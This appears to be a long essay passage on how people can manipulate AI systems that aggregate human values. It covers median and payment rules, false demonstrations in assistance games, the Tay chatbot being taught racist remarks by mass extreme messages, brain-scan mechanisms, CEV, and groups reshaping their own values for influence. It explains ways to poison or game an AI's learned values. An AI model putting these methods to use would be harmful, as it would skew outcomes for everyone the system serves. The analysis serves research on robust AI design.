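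The first part of the limit depends on the claim that the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. This is true if people's weights are spread evenly around the average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so turning the feature up would be best. The median stays at −0.1 however many people take part, so the method turns the feature all the way down.

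The box is also unrealistic for many features. Suppose more caution means less helpfulness, and the possible combinations of the two form a quarter circle instead of a box. The best behaviour then has helpfulness and caution in the same ratio as their median weights. Ana's true weights are 2 for helpfulness and 4 for caution, Ben's are 1 and 1, and Cleo's are 3 and 3.

| | Median weight on helpfulness | Median weight on caution | Ratio |
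|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Ana claims 1.5 for helpfulness | 1.5 | 3 | 1 to 2 |

Ana wants a ratio of 1 to 2, and she gets exactly that by lying. Most choices a governing AI would face involve trade-offs like this, because money, land and time used for one thing are not available for another.

### Payments, reputations and trained rules

Payments let developers still aim to maximise total value, so a minority with strong preferences still counts. The VCG scheme by Landolt and colleagues also has a version for repeated decisions, in which the planner spends some rounds asking questions and others acting on the answers. The average loss per round falls roughly in proportion to 1/∛T, where T is the number of rounds, so a thousand times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth. Landolt and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations of an electricity market. Kleine Buening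 and colleagues object that payments are often impractical.

Reputation can replace money when someone can later check the answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation app that uses drivers' reports to improve a language model's traffic predictions. Each driver reports how likely it is that a road is congested. The app combines the reports, giving some drivers more weight than others. It later checks the reports against road sensors and reduces each driver's weight in proportion to the square of her error.

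Whether people do best by reporting honestly depends on the exact formula used to weight their reports. Suppose a driver is 60% sure that a road is congested. The truth counts as 1 if the road is congested and 0 if it isn't. In an example by Hao and Duan, a cruder system gives a weight of 1 to anyone within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 to anyone within 0.5, and 0 to everyone else. If she reports 60%, her expected weight is 0.3. If she reports 80% or more, it is 0.6, so she does better by exaggerating. With squared errors, reporting 60% gives an expected error of 0.24 and reporting 100% gives 0.4, so honesty is best.

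Hao and Duan compare their scheme with three others. The first rewards people for matching the likely majority answer, so they can gain by going along with it. The second reduces people's weights exponentially as their errors add up, and some can gain by exaggerating. The third takes the median, which keeps people honest but doesn't identify who is most accurate. Hao and Duan's own scheme comes close to the accuracy of the best driver, and the average gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

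This works because the drivers want weight and because it's possible to check whether a road is congested. A governing AI could use the same idea for factual questions, such as whether a dam would flood a valley, but no sensor can check whether someone really values the valley more than the electricity. The drivers in this model also don't care what the app does with their reports. Someone who cared about one decision could answer accurately for years to build up weight, then lie when that decision came up.

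Designers can also have a machine search for a rule that gives people no reason to lie. An and Du describe neural networks that learn to run auctions, deciding who gets each item and what they pay. During training, the designers penalise the network according to how much a bidder could gain by lying. To measure that gain, they have to find the best lie, and a weak search will miss it. An and Du warn that a rule can seem to rule out profitable lies in training and then fail when someone searches harder for one. People could use capable AI assistants to do that harder search.

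### Learning from behaviour

An AI that learned by watching what people do would not need labellers. In one version of this, called an assistance game, the AI tries to help a person but starts out unsure of her goals, and learns about them from her actions. When the AI serves only one person, the two share a goal, so she has good reason to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that their goals diverge when the AI serves several people, because it tries to maximise the total of everyone's values while each person wants it to favour her own.

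A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), applies Gibbard's theorem on game forms to this problem. Each person gives the AI a demonstration, which is a sequence of actions, and the AI then acts on what it has learned from all the demonstrations. Because demonstrations are actions in a game form, the limits on game forms apply to them.

A person can also easily find a false demonstration that works in their favour. The paper examines a common method in which the AI looks for goals that would make its behaviour match the average demonstration. Suppose Ana and Ben each plant ten flower beds, and the AI copies the average when it plants the town's ten beds. Ana plants roses in two beds, and Ben wants the town to have six beds of roses. If Ben plants roses in six beds, the AI will plant them in four. If he plants roses in all ten, the AI will plant the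 six he wants.

To get the result she wants, a demonstrator should generally multiply it by the number of demonstrators and subtract what the others do. If the resulting demonstration is physically impossible, a computer has to search for the closest possible one. Fickinger and colleagues show that this search takes only polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the problem grows. The difficulty of finding an effective lie therefore doesn't protect the system here either.

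Having to act out a lie does limit how much one person can change the result in a large group. If two other people each plant two beds with roses, Ben would have to plant fourteen to raise the average to six. He has only ten, so the highest average he can reach is about 4.7. With a thousand neighbours, he could hardly change the result by himself.

Fickinger and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment, with 5 by 6 squares and three features. Two simulated people each gave one demonstration of 40 steps. The second person liked the first two features about equally and placed no value on the third. When the first person liked only the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating her real preferences. When the first person liked only the third feature, the program found a false demonstration that served the second person better. Whether she should lie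 therefore depended on the other person's goals, as the theorem implies. The test shows that such lies exist and that a computer can find them, but it provides little evidence of how often real people would look for them.

### Making false behaviour costly

A false demonstration can be unpleasant. Ben has to live with ten beds of roses in his own garden when he wanted only six. Fickinger and colleagues use this cost to encourage honesty. They assume that a person wants to maximise

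β × (the value to her of her own demonstration) + (the value to her of what the AI does afterwards).

The number β measures how much a person's own actions matter to her compared with the AI's. Suppose all values are whole numbers from 0 to M. If she demonstrates anything but her best option, she loses at least 1, weighted by β. The most she can gain from the AI is M. So if β is greater than M, lying can never benefit her overall, whatever method the AI uses. When values need not be whole numbers, β must be greater than M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and an option she likes less. If someone likes a second option almost as much as her best, γ is very small and β must be very large.

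A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each person's values for the options are at least 0 and add up to 1. A voter has a reason to abandon her favourite only when one of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. If she votes honestly, all three options tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins. So when β is 0, she should lie if her second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of a third of all possible preferences.

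Now suppose β is 1 and voting for an option means trying it first, as when each person eats at the restaurant she votes for before the group goes out together. If she votes falsely, she loses the difference in value between her first and second choices. She should lie only if her second choice is worth more than 1/3 plus that difference. This is true of only a ninth of possible preferences.

The same calculation for any β gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β).

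| β | Share of preferences for which lying can pay |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 11.1% |
| 0.1 | 27.8% |
| 0.01 | 32.7% |
| 0 | 33.3% |

In the gridworld, the second person had a reason to be honest only once β was above about 100, and the total value then rose significantly.

Fickinger and colleagues also propose a method in which the AI controls what people get from their demonstrations. In each round everyone picks an action, and the AI carries out each person's pick only if that person has not picked it before. People would rather have good things sooner, so they pick actions in order of preference. An action earns one point from each person who picks it first, half a point from each who picks it second, a third from each who picks it third, and so on. Finally, the AI chooses an action with a probability proportional to its points.

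In the worst case, the best action is worth about √(M log M) times the average result, where M is now the number of actions. This guarantee does not depend on the number of people, so it is far better than 1/k when there are many people and few options. But it requires the AI to stop early about half the time and pick an action at random. That would be reckless for an AI choosing among possible futures, though it might be acceptable for a household robot choosing a chore.

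### Would the cost still matter under a governing AI?

A governing AI would make β, the weight a person gives to her demonstration, very small. Fickinger and colleagues note that this weight shrinks the more often the AI will act afterwards. They also show that when it is small enough, the only deterministic methods that keep people honest are dictatorships and methods with two possible results. If an AI watches people for a week and then governs them for fifty years (about 2,600 weeks), and every week counts equally, β is 1/2,600. In the plurality example, lying could then benefit a person for 33.3% of preferences, practically the same as if lying had no downside.

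The AI could watch people for longer. Few would fake their whole way of life for thirty years to influence it, and faking choices such as where to live or whether to have children would require especially large sacrifices. But β measures these sacrifices relative to everything the AI will do later. If the AI's decisions shape the world for centuries, someone who cares about the distant future might accept thirty uncomfortable years.

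A large population probably does more to keep people honest than the burden of behaving falsely does. To someone who cares only about her own life, a 1 in 110,000 chance of improving the next 2,600 weeks, as in the coin-tossing vote, is worth about as much as improving four hours for certain. A week of living falsely would outweigh that gain if the harm per week is anywhere near the benefit per week. This protection has the same gaps as in a large vote. For example, a government could order millions of its citizens to behave in a certain way while the AI was observing them.

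Many of the easiest signals to collect, such as clicks, searches and posts, also cost almost nothing to fake. If an AI ignored these and counted only expensive behaviour, rich people could afford to fake more than poor people. What poor people do also often reflects what they can afford rather than what they want.

### Manipulation of real systems

The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people who talked to it. Fickinger and colleagues recount that pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. The researchers blame several weaknesses. Users knew that Tay was learning from them. Microsoft wanted it to talk like a normal person, while many users wanted to be entertained, and the pranksters wanted a different kind of entertainment from everyone else. The pranksters got their way by sending a great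 many very extreme messages.

Tay had no formal rule for combining people's values, and the pranksters may not have been hiding what they wanted. But their extreme messages, like Ben's ten beds of roses, pulled the result much further than moderate ones would have. They also gained more influence than other users by sending so many messages, which a rule with one ballot per person would have prevented.

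Hao and Duan cite two examples of people misreporting for money or influence. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, gave false answers to screening questions about their background, experience or devices to get better-paid work. Weather forecasters have exaggerated the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence over a platform's final forecast. The Mechanical Turk example is more worrying for AI developers, because some have recruited labellers there. A labeller who lies about her background to get the job also misleads developers about whose values the model has learned.

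Fickinger and colleagues argue that the Tay incident would not have happened if the chatbot had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages can have consequences. That seems likely, but those consequences depend on whether employers dislike a message, not on whether it is sincere. Someone with an unpopular opinion would have a reason to hide it, and someone who agreed with her boss could exaggerate without being penalized. Ben's roses are different because the penalty comes from his own preferences, so he bears it only if he is lying.

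## Does reading extrapolated values remove the reason to lie?

People can mislead the training methods described so far because those methods learn from what people choose to do, such as picking an answer or planting roses. CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want after further reflection. That AI could work from a readout of each person's brain, so it would not need to ask them anything.

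### The case for yes

Tess ranks the four policies B, A, C, D, and she could make B win a Borda count by claiming to like A least. An AI that has read her brain knows that A is her second choice, that she plans to lie, and why. It gives A the two points for second place whatever she writes on her ballot, and A wins.

Reading minds could even correct falsehoods that people believe about themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but says he wants to do it because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks at Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalisation. Fred may believe his own explanation. If so, a rule that rewarded him for honesty would not have uncovered his real motive.

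Designers could also pick whichever rule they thought fairest, instead of accepting the drawbacks of rules that reward honesty. Medians ignore how strongly people feel, and random dictatorships give up compromises. People wouldn't need to understand the rule either. Some medical graduates misreport their preferences even when this can only hurt them, but the same mistake would have no effect if the AI ignored what people reported.

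### What the argument assumes

A formula shows what this argument depends on. Let v be a person's values, a everything she does, and e(v, a) the AI's reading of her. If f is the aggregation rule and there are n people, the result is

x = f(e(v₁, a₁), …, e(vₙ, aₙ)).

In an ordinary vote, the reading is just the ballot, so it depends only on a. Suppose instead that the reading depends only on v. For any given set of values, every combination of actions then leads to the same result, so nobody can gain by acting falsely. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply, because it restricts only game forms with at least three possible outcomes, and this one has a single outcome. The rule f could still be manipulable. If f is the Borda count, Tess could gain by lying as soon as the AI went back to collecting ballots.

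The result x is independent of people's actions if four conditions hold:

- **Accurate reading.** The AI reads a person's values correctly whatever she does. A reading that was always wrong in the same way would also leave people no reason to lie, but the result would not reflect what they want.
- **Values fixed beforehand.** Nobody's actions change anyone's values. Otherwise the AI will accurately read the changed values.
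- **A fixed population.** Nobody's actions change who is on the list from 1 to n.
- **A fixed procedure.** Nobody's actions change f, e or the list of options.

The conditions match Tess's four routes to policy B, though neither Yudkowsky nor Baum puts the argument this way. They are also easy to overlook. Baum finds that researchers on AI and social choice have mostly treated people's values as fixed and given little attention to the possibility of changing them or changing who holds them. A real AI might not meet even the first condition.

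### Small distortions are enough

Most realistic readings would be imperfect but still useful. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study a model in which the claims a person can make depend on the truth about her. For instance, she may be able to exaggerate a little but not a lot. Fickinger and colleagues describe their approach as a softer version of this, in which false demonstrations are unpleasant for the demonstrator but still possible.

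Checks that catch only some lies can have odd effects. Suppose a clinic wants to treat people with moderate or severe pain, but not mild pain. Everyone wants treatment, and a scanner catches anyone who exaggerates their pain by two levels but not by one.

- If the clinic treats everyone who reports moderate or severe pain, people with mild pain will report moderate pain and get treated.
- If it treats only those who report severe pain, people with moderate pain will exaggerate and get treated. People with mild pain can't, because the scanner would catch them.

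The second policy treats the right people, but only because those with moderate pain lie. No policy that everyone answers honestly could do this. This could not happen without any checks, because then, by the revelation principle, whatever a rule can achieve can also be achieved by a rule that gives people no reason to lie. Green and Laffont worked out when the principle still holds under partial checks. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that their condition may be too restrictive, and consider rules under which people need not tell the truth. A governing AI that used such a rule might make good decisions while keeping a false record of what people value. It would also fail anyone with moderate pain who was too honest to exaggerate.

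Partial checks don't rule out the manipulation described by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem either. Suppose the AI reads rankings so well that a person can at most make it swap two neighbouring options. Tess can still make it read her ranking as B, C, A, D. A then falls to 7 points and ties with B, so if a coin toss settles ties, she has an even chance of getting B, her favourite.

The same problem affects every non-dictatorial rule that the theorem covers. To see why, suppose a rule never rewards a swap of neighbours.

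1. If moving Y above its neighbour X changes the winner, it must change it from X to Y. Any other two winners would be in the same order on both ballots, so a person whose honest ballot was one of the two could gain by submitting the other.
2. Suppose a larger lie elects W. Take that false ballot and move W to the top, one swap at a time. W keeps winning, because no option moves above it. Then put the other options in their honest order. W still wins, because none of these swaps involves it.
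3. Now move W down to its honest place. Each swap puts an option above W that the voter really does prefer to W. So either W goes on winning or the winner becomes something she likes better.

Her ballot is now honest, and the outcome is W or something she likes better. She therefore can't gain from a larger lie either, so the rule is strategyproof and, by the theorem, dictatorial. Under any non-dictatorial rule, then, somebody can sometimes gain from a single swap.

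If the AI reads people's values more accurately, fewer lies should benefit the liar, since a small distortion changes the outcome only when the result is close. But small distortions add up when many people make the same one. If each place in a ranking is worth one point, and ten million people each made the AI rank option A one place too low, A would lose ten million points.

### An experiment with brain scans

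Even an inaccurate reading of people's values can encourage honesty if it affects what they pay. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (Krajbich, 2009) describes an experiment on public goods that Krajbich ran at Caltech with Colin Camerer, John Ledyard and Antonio Rangel. People enjoy public goods, such as clean air, whether or not they help pay for them. If people who report a higher value have to pay a larger share of the cost, they have a reason to understate how much they want the good.

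Ten people each played 50 rounds, one person at a time, in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In every round, the experimenters assigned the participant to a group of 5 to 25 people and told her what an abstract public good was worth to her, either a low value ($0 to $2) or a high one ($8 to $10). She then reported "low" or "high". The good cost $5 per group member, and the group got it if the reported values, counted as $1 for "low" and $9 for "high", totaled more than the cost.

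A computer program later guessed each value from the brain activity recorded when the person first saw it. To make each guess, the program learned from her other 49 rounds. Its guess had no effect on whether the group got the good. It only affected what she paid if they did:

| Her report | Program guesses high | Program guesses low |
|---|---|---|
| High | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

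Everyone in the group then paid or received an equal extra amount, so that the payments exactly covered the cost.

Krajbich's doctoral thesis (2011) explains why people do better by being honest. If we ignore the equal adjustment and the program is right 60% of the time, someone with a high value expects to pay 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7 if she is honest and 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10 if she lies. Someone with a low value expects to pay nothing if she is honest and $10 if she lies. For honesty to be best for both, the program only has to be right more than about 55% of the time.

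In the 1970s, Green and Laffont proved that no strategyproof payment rule that uses only people's reports can always pick the best option and balance its budget. Krajbich's rule also uses brain scans, so it can do both, and people can expect to gain by taking part.

The experimenters told participants that the program had been 60% accurate in an earlier trial with 14 people. Participants were honest 99.5% of the time when their value was high and 96.5% when it was low. The groups' total gain was 93% of what a perfectly informed planner could have achieved. Krajbich calculated that the best rule using reports alone would have achieved 23%.

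Participants' belief in the scanner kept them honest more than its accuracy did. The program was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it may have done no better than chance. But participants got no feedback during the experiment, and when asked afterwards they guessed on average that it had been right 64% of the time. The experimenters had also shown them calculations proving that honesty was their best strategy, and tested them on the instructions. The study had only ten participants. It is good evidence that people can respond to such a scheme, but it does little to show that a scanner could enforce it.

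Participants were free to try to control their brain activity, though they had little opportunity to learn how. Krajbich accepts that the method might fail if people could interfere with the scanner, but adds that they have a reason to cooperate because they earn more when it is accurate. This is true of honest people, but not of someone who can control both her report and her scan. If her value is high, she loses $1 by being honest, even with a perfect scanner, but earns $20 by reporting "low" and producing a matching scan.

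### What carries over to a governing AI

In *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design*, Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel (2017) describe the results obtained with such measurements by then as applying to simple settings. A governing AI would be much harder to design. The general theorem in Krajbich's thesis relies on money payments, so it has the same problem as VCG payments when a decision could change the value of money.

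Penalties also fall on honest people whenever the AI misreads them. Before the adjustment, an honest participant with a low value would have to pay $30 about four times in ten for something worth at most $2 to her. Each participant's earnings depended on her average over 50 rounds, which reduced the effect of these errors, but a permanent decision about the future happens only once, so there would be no other rounds to average over.

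An AI could act directly on its readings, without payments. In an article from Caltech, Rangel imagines scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway, instead of holding a vote. The readings would decide the result, so they would need to be unbiased. Yudkowsky points out that predicting humanity as a whole matters more for the AI than predicting any individual. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something without knowing which people would. Random errors largely cancel out in a population of billions, but deliberate distortions in the same direction do not.

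An AI could guard against manipulation by relying mainly on general facts about human psychology, which no individual can change. But it would then miss much of what makes each person's values different. The more it learns from a particular person's life, the more she may be able to influence what it learns. Yudkowsky wants people's choices to matter. He writes that even a passing whim counts for something in a person's extrapolated volition, and he expects CEV to give way to direct voting once people are wise enough. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would then apply to their votes.

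Extrapolated values are also very hard to check. Krajbich's program could learn from examples with known answers because the experimenters had assigned the values, but nobody assigns people's values about the wider world. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, compared people's brain activity with the values they stated for environmental proposals. They found no correlation for individuals or for the group. In some participants, stated values did correlate with activity in an area associated with cognitive control and changes of decision strategy. The scans may have missed what people valued, or their answers may not have expressed a settled value. An AI that found such a mismatch would have to decide whether to believe the person or the scan.

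With extrapolated values, the AI has to predict what would happen after changes that may never take place. Yudkowsky distinguishes these predictions by their "distance" from the person's present self:

- At a short distance, she would agree as soon as someone explained. The AI can test this. It can tell Fred which box holds the diamond and see whether he asks for it.
- At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument. A test could take years, and by the end the person would no longer be the one the AI started with.
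- At a long distance, her present self would find the prediction incomprehensible, so she could neither confirm nor reject it.

Success with diamonds is therefore weak evidence of success with the far future. Ethics may also limit the AI's predictions, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky accepts that avoiding such simulations could make the AI less accurate about individuals and might bias its predictions. These problems would also make manipulation harder to detect. If people distorted the AI's long-distance predictions, nobody would have a correct answer to compare them with.

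### Could extrapolated people be strategic?

If the reading is perfect, the AI predicts a Tess who knows more and has thought longer than the real one. This wiser Tess may understand how the AI will combine everyone's values, and may want to use that knowledge to get policy B. Yudkowsky does not discuss misreporting by extrapolated people, so the arguments on both sides here are inferences from his essay.

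The argument against strategy is that extrapolated Tess submits no report. The AI predicts what she would want and does not act on what she would say to get it. She might want the AI to believe that she dislikes A, but the AI would know that A was still her second choice. Yudkowsky describes the extrapolation as answering "a question of simple fact" about each mind. If that is right, the original argument still works, with v now standing for extrapolated values.

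Extrapolated people may also have less to gain by lying. Yudkowsky expects some disagreements to disappear when people get their facts right, reason better and discard impulses they would rather not have. If everyone ended up with the same ranking, and the rule always chose an option that everyone ranked first, nobody could gain by misreporting. But goodwill alone would not be enough to prevent lying, because a kinder Tess who believed that policy A would cause terrible suffering might consider it her duty to lie.

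Extrapolated people could still act strategically, the argument goes, because under CEV the AI works out which of their desires they want included before it works out what they want. This lets Fred exclude his hatred of Steve, but it could also let Tess ask the AI to leave out her liking for A. If the AI agreed and put A at the bottom of her ranking, B would win, as it did when she cast a false ballot. Yet she would not have lied, because she really does want the AI to ignore that preference.

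People could also care about how far the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Someone with muddled convictions would therefore have a reason to want the AI to extrapolate her until they became firm. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who want the AI to extrapolate past humanity's present opposition, far enough that they expect everyone to have accepted Islam. They are sincere, but they choose how far the AI should extrapolate based on the result they hope to get.

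Yudkowsky describes extrapolated people as voting. He considers it a real possibility that 80% of them would be selfish and vote to include only themselves. He won't rule this out in advance, because designers who did so would impose their own choice on humanity. These voters would be open about what they want, but people willing to exclude others would probably be willing to cast misleading votes too. If the AI acts on such votes, they are actions in a game form, so Gibbard's theorem applies to predicted people as well as living ones.

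Extrapolation would also make people better strategists. They would know more about the rule and each other, and CEV extrapolates them as if they had grown up together, which would make coordination easier.

Both arguments can be right, because they are about different designs. Extrapolated people have no opportunity to be strategic if the AI reads their preferences and applies a fixed rule, but they do if it follows their votes or their wishes about how it should interpret them. The 2004 essay contains elements of both designs.

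If extrapolated people can respond to each other, the result also depends on how the AI runs the extrapolation. Suppose the AI predicts that Tess will vote B, C, D, A. If only Ruth responds, by voting A, C, D, B, then A wins with 6 points against 5 each for B and C. If Sam does the same, A and C tie, as they would in an ordinary vote. Yudkowsky says that the order of evaluation can't be circular, though the AI can repeat a calculation until it reaches a steady answer. When people act strategically, there may be several steady answers or none.

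A designer could try to separate sincere wishes from strategic ones. Fred would want the AI to ignore his hatred even if this made no difference to the result. Tess wants it to ignore her liking for A only because that would help B. The AI could grant a wish only if the person would still have it when the wish could not affect the result. But the AI would then sometimes overrule people on how to interpret them, which CEV is supposed to leave to them. Many people would also have both sincere and strategic reasons.

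The AI could also keep the predicted people ignorant of how it will combine their values, as Newberry and Ord do with their imaginary delegates. If the AI read real people's values perfectly, they could not exploit this ignorance through false reports, as they could in the parliament. But under CEV the AI also has to ask extrapolated people which procedure they would prefer, and they can't judge a procedure they know nothing about. The AI could predict each person twice, once without knowledge of the procedures, to learn what she wants for the world, and once with it, to learn which procedure she prefers. People could then act strategically only in choosing the procedure, but that choice could determine everything the AI does afterwards.

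## Would people change their own values to gain influence?

An AI that reads minds perfectly would ignore a person's lies about their values but respond if those values really changed. A person who wants more influence could therefore try to acquire values that the AI's aggregation rule will favour.

### The same choice as a lie

Under summed utility, Ana could get policy A by claiming that B was worth 0 to her instead of 0.6. Suppose the AI can read her mind, so lying won't work. She instead spends a year teaching herself to hate B, until it really is worth 0 to her. The AI reads this correctly and chooses A, which now beats B by 1.5 to 1. By her original values, she gains 0.4, the same as she would have gained by lying.

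The same reasoning works for any rule f. Let v be Ana's original values, w some other values, and o the values of everyone else. Ana gets f(w, o) by reporting w if the AI believes what people report, or by coming to hold w if it reads minds. When changing her values has no drawbacks of its own and she judges the result by v, choosing what to value is the same problem as choosing what to report.

Adopting values is now an action in a game form, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again, as long as people can adopt any ranking they like. Under every non-dictatorial rule the theorem covers, someone can sometimes get an outcome that is better by her original values if she adopts different ones.

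So even if an AI can read minds, designers can't choose a rule on fairness alone. A rule that gives people no reason to lie about their values also gives them no reason to change them, but designers who go back to such a rule must accept its drawbacks.

### What a liar avoids

Changing one's values usually takes time and effort. Ana spent a year changing hers, when lying would have taken a minute. Because one person hardly ever decides a large vote, few people would change their values for their own benefit.

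Ana also has to live with her new values, which matters most if her plan fails. Suppose C has no chance of winning, and her change gives A a probability p of beating B. By her original values, she can't lose, since she gets 1 if A wins and 0.6 if B wins. But after the change she hates B and gets 0 if it wins, so on average she gets only p. She would have got 0.6 with her original values if she hadn't changed them, so she ends up more satisfied on average only if p is above 60%.

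Whether Ana should change her values depends on how much weight she gives the self she would become. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values. His example is someone who would rather stay childless but might prefer being a parent after adopting. If Ana gives her earlier and later selves equal weight, she should change her values when p is above about 43%. Changing her values is exactly equivalent to lying about them only if she ignores her later self.

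The outcome is worse if Ben also teaches himself to hate A. The two policies then tie at 1 point each, and whoever loses the coin toss gets 0. If Ana and Ben had only lied, the loser would still have half liked the result, which would be worth 0.6 to Ana or 0.5 to Ben. The AI might also have found the compromise hidden by their lies through other means, but no compromise exists once both sides truly hate each other's policies.

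A change in values can also outlast the decision it was meant to influence. If A later proves impossible, Ana will no longer care whether the AI chooses B or C, although she much preferred B before the change. She could avoid this by changing back, which would work well if the AI read everyone's values once and then made a permanent decision. But if it kept reading values and revising its decisions, she would lose her advantage as soon as she changed back.

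People also have only partial control over what they value. They can choose their friends, reading and habits, but they can't be sure how these will change their values. This doesn't fully protect the rule from manipulation, because swapping two neighbouring options in a ranking is sometimes enough to change the result in a person's favour. But the person who would gain from the swap may be unable to make it.

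Finally, most people would refuse some changes even if they were easy. A father would probably turn down a pill that made him indifferent to his daughter, even if his indifference got her into a better school. He wants her to do well, but he also wants to go on loving her. A person who cares only about how the world turns out has no such objection, and can change her own values whenever that helps bring about the outcome she wants.

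### Zealots, movements and editable minds

These obstacles are weakest for people who already hold extreme views. A zealot who thinks compromise is a betrayal gives up little by learning to hate it. She may also believe that the fate of billions depends on the result, so even a tiny chance of changing it could seem worth a great personal sacrifice.

Organised groups could gain more influence than individuals by changing values, because they have more people. Religious orders, political parties and armies already shape their members' values through shared work, ritual and separation from people who disagree. A movement that expected an AI to read everyone's values could ask its members to go through similar training, and many would agree. Its leaders might plan this as a strategy while the members came to believe what they were taught, and an AI that examined a member would then find only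 sincere conviction.

Digital minds could most easily change their own values to gain influence. If the AI gave standing to minds that run as software, such a mind could edit one of its values directly, test the edit on a copy, and save a backup to restore after the decision. This would remove most of the difficulty, uncertainty and permanence of changing a value. Baum suggests that if outsiders could easily alter the values of artificial minds, this might be a reason to deny them standing. The same worry arises when a mind can alter itself, but denying standing to every editable mind would also exclude those that never edit their values to gain influence.

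CEV starts with living humans, so the first problem would be zealots and movements. Digital minds would matter if a later round included them or if humans became able to edit their own brains.

### Why it can pay to have the wrong values

Economists have studied a similar question since 1960, when Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can gain by committing themselves to act against their own interests. Values can serve as such a commitment. If someone is known to love revenge, for example, others will believe threats from her that they wouldn't believe from a calmer person.

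Suppose Ana and Ben sell fish at the same market. The price of a crate, in coins, is 12 minus the total number of crates they bring, and fishing costs them nothing. If both care only about income, each brings four crates. Now suppose Ana comes to love fishing so much that every crate she catches is worth an extra 3 coins to her. The table shows their earnings but not her enjoyment.

| Who loves fishing | Ana's crates | Ben's crates | Ana's income | Ben's income |
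|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Ana, and Ben knows | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Ana, but Ben doesn't know | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both, and both know | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Ana loves fishing, so she catches more than is good for her income. If Ben knows this, he expects her to flood the market and cuts back, and she earns more than before. But she loses money if he doesn't know, because he then brings his usual four crates.

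In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) gave each player a true payoff and a "disposition", a distortion that makes her pursue something slightly different. They proved that if the other players can see the disposition and respond to it, then in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of it raises the player's true payoff. The useful direction depends on the game, so a little altruism may help in one and a little spite in another.

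They explain that a small distortion does a person almost no direct harm, because she loses very little by moving slightly away from her best choice. The effect on other people's behaviour is usually much larger. A love of fishing worth only 0.1 coins per crate would cost Ana 0.0025 coins of income if Ben didn't respond, but when he does, she ends up about 0.13 coins ahead.

Most of this research concerns evolution, in which values that bring success spread from person to person. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) credit Güth and Yaari (1992) with the most influential early model. In their two-player game, people who knew each other's preferences did well by returning good for good and harm for harm, which allowed that disposition to last. Alger and Weibull conclude from the wider literature that evolution favours pure material self-interest only if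 preferences are private and people meet at random in a large population. If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, other types can displace self-interested people in virtually all games.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares visible and hidden preferences within one model. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs, meaning that nobody could raise their true payoff by changing only their own behaviour. Ana's hidden love of fishing does not meet this condition. But a disposition may survive if it is partly visible. In an example by Heifetz and colleagues, dispositions lasted when other people saw them only some of the time, saw them inaccurately, or had to rely on costly signals.

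If an AI reads everyone's values directly, Ana doesn't need Ben to notice that she has come to hate policy B, because the AI will detect the change and adjust the outcome under its rule. If the AI only collected ballots, she would have no reason to change, since a lie would get her the same result with less effort. So as the AI gets better at reading values, lying becomes less useful and changing one's values becomes more useful.

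Dekel and colleagues also show, more hopefully, that when preferences are visible, only efficient outcomes are stable. In the fishing example, two people who love fishing earn 10 each, but they would earn 18 each if both brought three crates. People who held back only when they recognised their own kind would earn more than the rest and become more common. But this process takes many encounters, with successful people growing in number after each, and a permanent decision by a governing AI leaves no time for it.

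None of this shows that people would deliberately change their values, but a rule could change people's values without anyone planning it. If an AI used a rule that favoured uncompromising people for several generations, uncompromising movements would get more of what they wanted. Others might then copy them, and their values could spread.

### The values that CEV rewards

In the 2004 essay on CEV, agreement counts for more if people support it "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and for less if their wishes are unpredictable or muddled. Yudkowsky calls a wish muddled if it contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only while she doesn't have one.

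One defensible way to combine values, according to Baum, is to give more weight to strongly held positions. But this rewards people for becoming passionate and shutting out doubt. In Yudkowsky's example, a firm 10% of humanity might counter a muddled 60%. If the two sides are exactly balanced, each person in the minority counts as much as six people in the majority. If a sixth of the majority then became as firm as the minority, the majority would outweigh the minority by 110 to 60.

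If the rest of the majority followed, everyone would count equally again and the larger side would win 60 to 10. The same happens when everyone exaggerates under summed utility, except that these people would really have become fanatics. They would also have lost the doubts that might have led the AI to a better answer.

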